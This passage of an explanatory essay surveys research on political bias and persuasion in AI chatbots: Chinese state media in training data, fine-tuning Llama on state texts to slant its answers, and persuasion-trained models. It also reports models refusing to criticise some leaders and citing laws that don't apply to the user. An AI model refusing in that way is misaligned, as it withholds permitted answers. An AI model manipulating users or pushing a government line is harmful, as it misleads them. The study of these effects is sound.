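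Chinese models abroad mostly describe events with a certain emphasis rather than argue for a policy. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to this situation. In it, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a factually accurate one that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side.

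People who read GPT-4o's version gave more liberal answers to related questions than people who read Wikipedia's, by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen GPT-4o reader would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, against 50% if the text made no difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal viewpoint, the standardised effect doubled to 0.28.

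The comparison shows only that the texts differed, not which was closer to neutral. Daniel Karell, the senior author, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects were modest "but could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The effects could also fade within days, and the study didn't test either possibility.

A developer that set out to persuade people could have a larger effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both mattered more than model size or tailoring arguments to the person. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

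So a government could run a persuasive chatbot by training an existing open-weight model, without needing the world's most advanced one. The open-weight model might as easily be American as Chinese. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed the American defence budget with chatbots that argued for raising or cutting it. The results suggested that the chatbots swayed people whose values fit the arguments but pushed others away. This conflicts with Fisher and colleagues' results, perhaps because most people already have a view on defence spending and few have one on covenant marriage.

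If that is the reason, Chinese models would most influence people who know little about China and have no strong feelings about it. A Kenyan student who asks about Xinjiang for an essay would be easier to influence than a Taiwanese voter who asks about Taiwan. But most of these experiments tested Americans on American subjects, shortly after a single session. None was designed to measure whether foreigners think better of Beijing after months of using a Chinese chatbot.

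### Whether it helps to know about the bias

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised a model's bias shifted their views just as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. An experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, tested a biased assistant that suggested text as people wrote. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them before or afterwards didn't change its effect on their attitudes.

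Two other studies found that warnings can make AI models less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to correct. The correction had a 28% smaller effect on people who were first told that the model was biased against their party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before a conversation also gave some protection.

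The type of warning may explain part of the disagreement. Being told that a chatbot opposes your party gives you a reason to resist it, but a general notice about bias may not. For some users, knowing that DeepSeek is Chinese could work like the stronger warning. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. A person who uses a homework app built on Qwen may get no warning at all, because the app's maker needn't mention the model.

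### Chinese state media in American models

Users who avoid Chinese models are still exposed to some influence from the Chinese state. Companies everywhere train models on web text, and much of the political text in Chinese comes from the government or has passed its censors.

Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate in Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

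Blocking the websites of state newspapers wouldn't remove all of this. One of the researchers told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that the same phrases move through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like part of the general information environment.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether the companies' models had memorised such text. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general Chinese web. This suggests the companies had trained on the material but doesn't show how much it changed the models' answers.

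Researchers further trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

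Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, gives an example from a version of Llama trained on 64,000 state-scripted texts. The original Llama answered that China is an autocracy, while the retrained version called it democratic and used the Communist Party's phrase "people's democracy".

This experiment shows that state media can change a model, but the 80% figure isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. Llama's training ended with a concentrated batch of state media, whereas commercial models are trained on such text mixed with a vast amount of other material, and their developers then train them to answer carefully.

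The team therefore compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people, who didn't know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov reports that this figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-4o at 84%. When the team later repeated the tests on current models, the answers from all of them were still more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English.

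Some of the gap could have other causes, since text in any language reflects its writers' outlook, and people who write in Chinese may praise their government sincerely. The researchers looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, each with one dominant language. In countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English, but the difference was small where the press was free. This makes patriotism alone a less convincing explanation, though the link between press freedom and the models' answers is still a correlation.

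*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided much of the problem of comparing languages by asking seven American models the same questions in simplified characters and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar were the same, but much more of the online text in simplified characters has passed through mainland censorship. The researchers trained a program to tell censored from uncensored Chinese text, and it classified 91% of a set of news articles correctly.

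The paper reports evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but the results are less uniform than that suggests. When questioned in Chinese, only GPT-4o showed bias on all four kinds of test. On the most direct test, four models' answers in simplified characters resembled censored text more than their answers in traditional characters did. One of the four, Llama 3.2, showed a difference for random nouns too, so something other than censorship may explain its result. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern. This test therefore gives clear evidence of censorship bias only for GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini.

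People outside China who read Chinese are the most exposed to this slant. A dissident in Toronto who asks ChatGPT about Chinese politics in simplified characters can get an answer shaped by China's political controls, even though no Chinese company is involved. Asking in English would reduce the slant.

Chinese models still seem to favour China more than other models do. In the team's later comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Banning Chinese models, or choosing not to use them, would therefore reduce this influence but not end it.

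### What governments say they want to export

American officials present their country's AI as the democratic choice. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan argued that open-weight models could become global standards and that America needed leading ones founded on American values. Earlier that year, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.

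That promise is hard to keep even without pressure from a foreign government. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, most of them American. The models refused to criticize leaders of countries with restrictive speech laws more than twice as often as leaders of freer countries. When refusing, they sometimes cited laws against insulting the Thai or Cambodian king, which didn't apply to the person asking. Two American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of these requests, so companies can avoid the problem.

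Official Chinese statements emphasise access more than values. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its political system. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang offered to share Chinese AI products and experience, especially with developing countries.

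Free weights make this offer credible, and a poor country may care more about an affordable model than about its answers on Taiwan. But the Chinese government, which opposes manipulation through AI, also requires public chatbots in China to uphold "core socialist values", and models carry some of the resulting slant abroad. Neither Waight and colleagues nor the Oversight Board showed that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. Much of the slant that reaches foreigners may be a by-product of rules meant for people in China, but that would not make it easier for users to spot.

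Many people also object to the values in American models. Buyl and colleagues found that Western models were particularly favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and multiculturalism, while models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were much less so. A religious conservative in Riyadh could reasonably see Gemini as foreign influence. President Trump made a similar complaint within the United States in his order against "woke" AI.

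Buyl and colleagues doubt that regulators can solve this by demanding neutrality, because people disagree about what is neutral and a government could use that demand to suppress its critics. They would prefer that companies disclose their design choices and that no single model dominate. They also think governments may respond to their results by supporting models that reflect local views.

Some developers are already doing this. When Buyl and colleagues questioned models in French and Spanish, the results for Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, differed from those for the other models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages filtered Russian state propaganda from its training data. They filtered partly by website, using sources such as the Latvian media regulator's list of restricted domains, and partly by topic. For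 example, Russian law punishes some opinions about gay rights, so Russian text on that subject gives a distorted picture of what Russians think.

This kind of filtering requires the developers to decide which views count as propaganda, and a less democratic government could use the same method to remove its opponents' views. Also, if a national model is much worse than Claude or DeepSeek, most people will ignore it, and its values will have little effect on them.

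### Replacing the values in open weights

A country can also change the values of a good foreign model, which costs far less than building its own. This may take little text. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, 6,400 documents were enough to shift Llama's answers. A ministry could do the same with local newspapers or schoolbooks.

A model's American origin may not determine its values after local developers have retrained it. In Buyl and colleagues' study, the Saudi model Silma was at the conservative end of the range, even though its makers built it on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end. The comparison is rough because Gemma and Gemini are different models, and the study didn't test Gemma by itself.

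The same should be possible with a Chinese model, although removing political limits can leave slanted or false answers. Developers also have to know what to look for. A team in Jakarta that adapts Qwen would probably notice if it handled Indonesian history badly, but might never test what it says about Tibet. The original developer's choices remain unless someone changes them, and each new version of the base model brings them back.

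Closed models allow some of this too. Fisher and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a partisan slant with hidden instructions alone. A local company could do that with Claude, but only within Anthropic's rules and while Anthropic sells to it. Nobody can enforce such rules on a company that runs a model from downloaded weights.

Open-weight models therefore spread their developers' values mainly to people who use them as released. For everyone else, whoever retrains or runs the model, usually a company or a government, chooses its values. A democratic government could remove Beijing's limits, and an authoritarian one could replace them with its own. Either way, most citizens would use the model without knowing what had changed.
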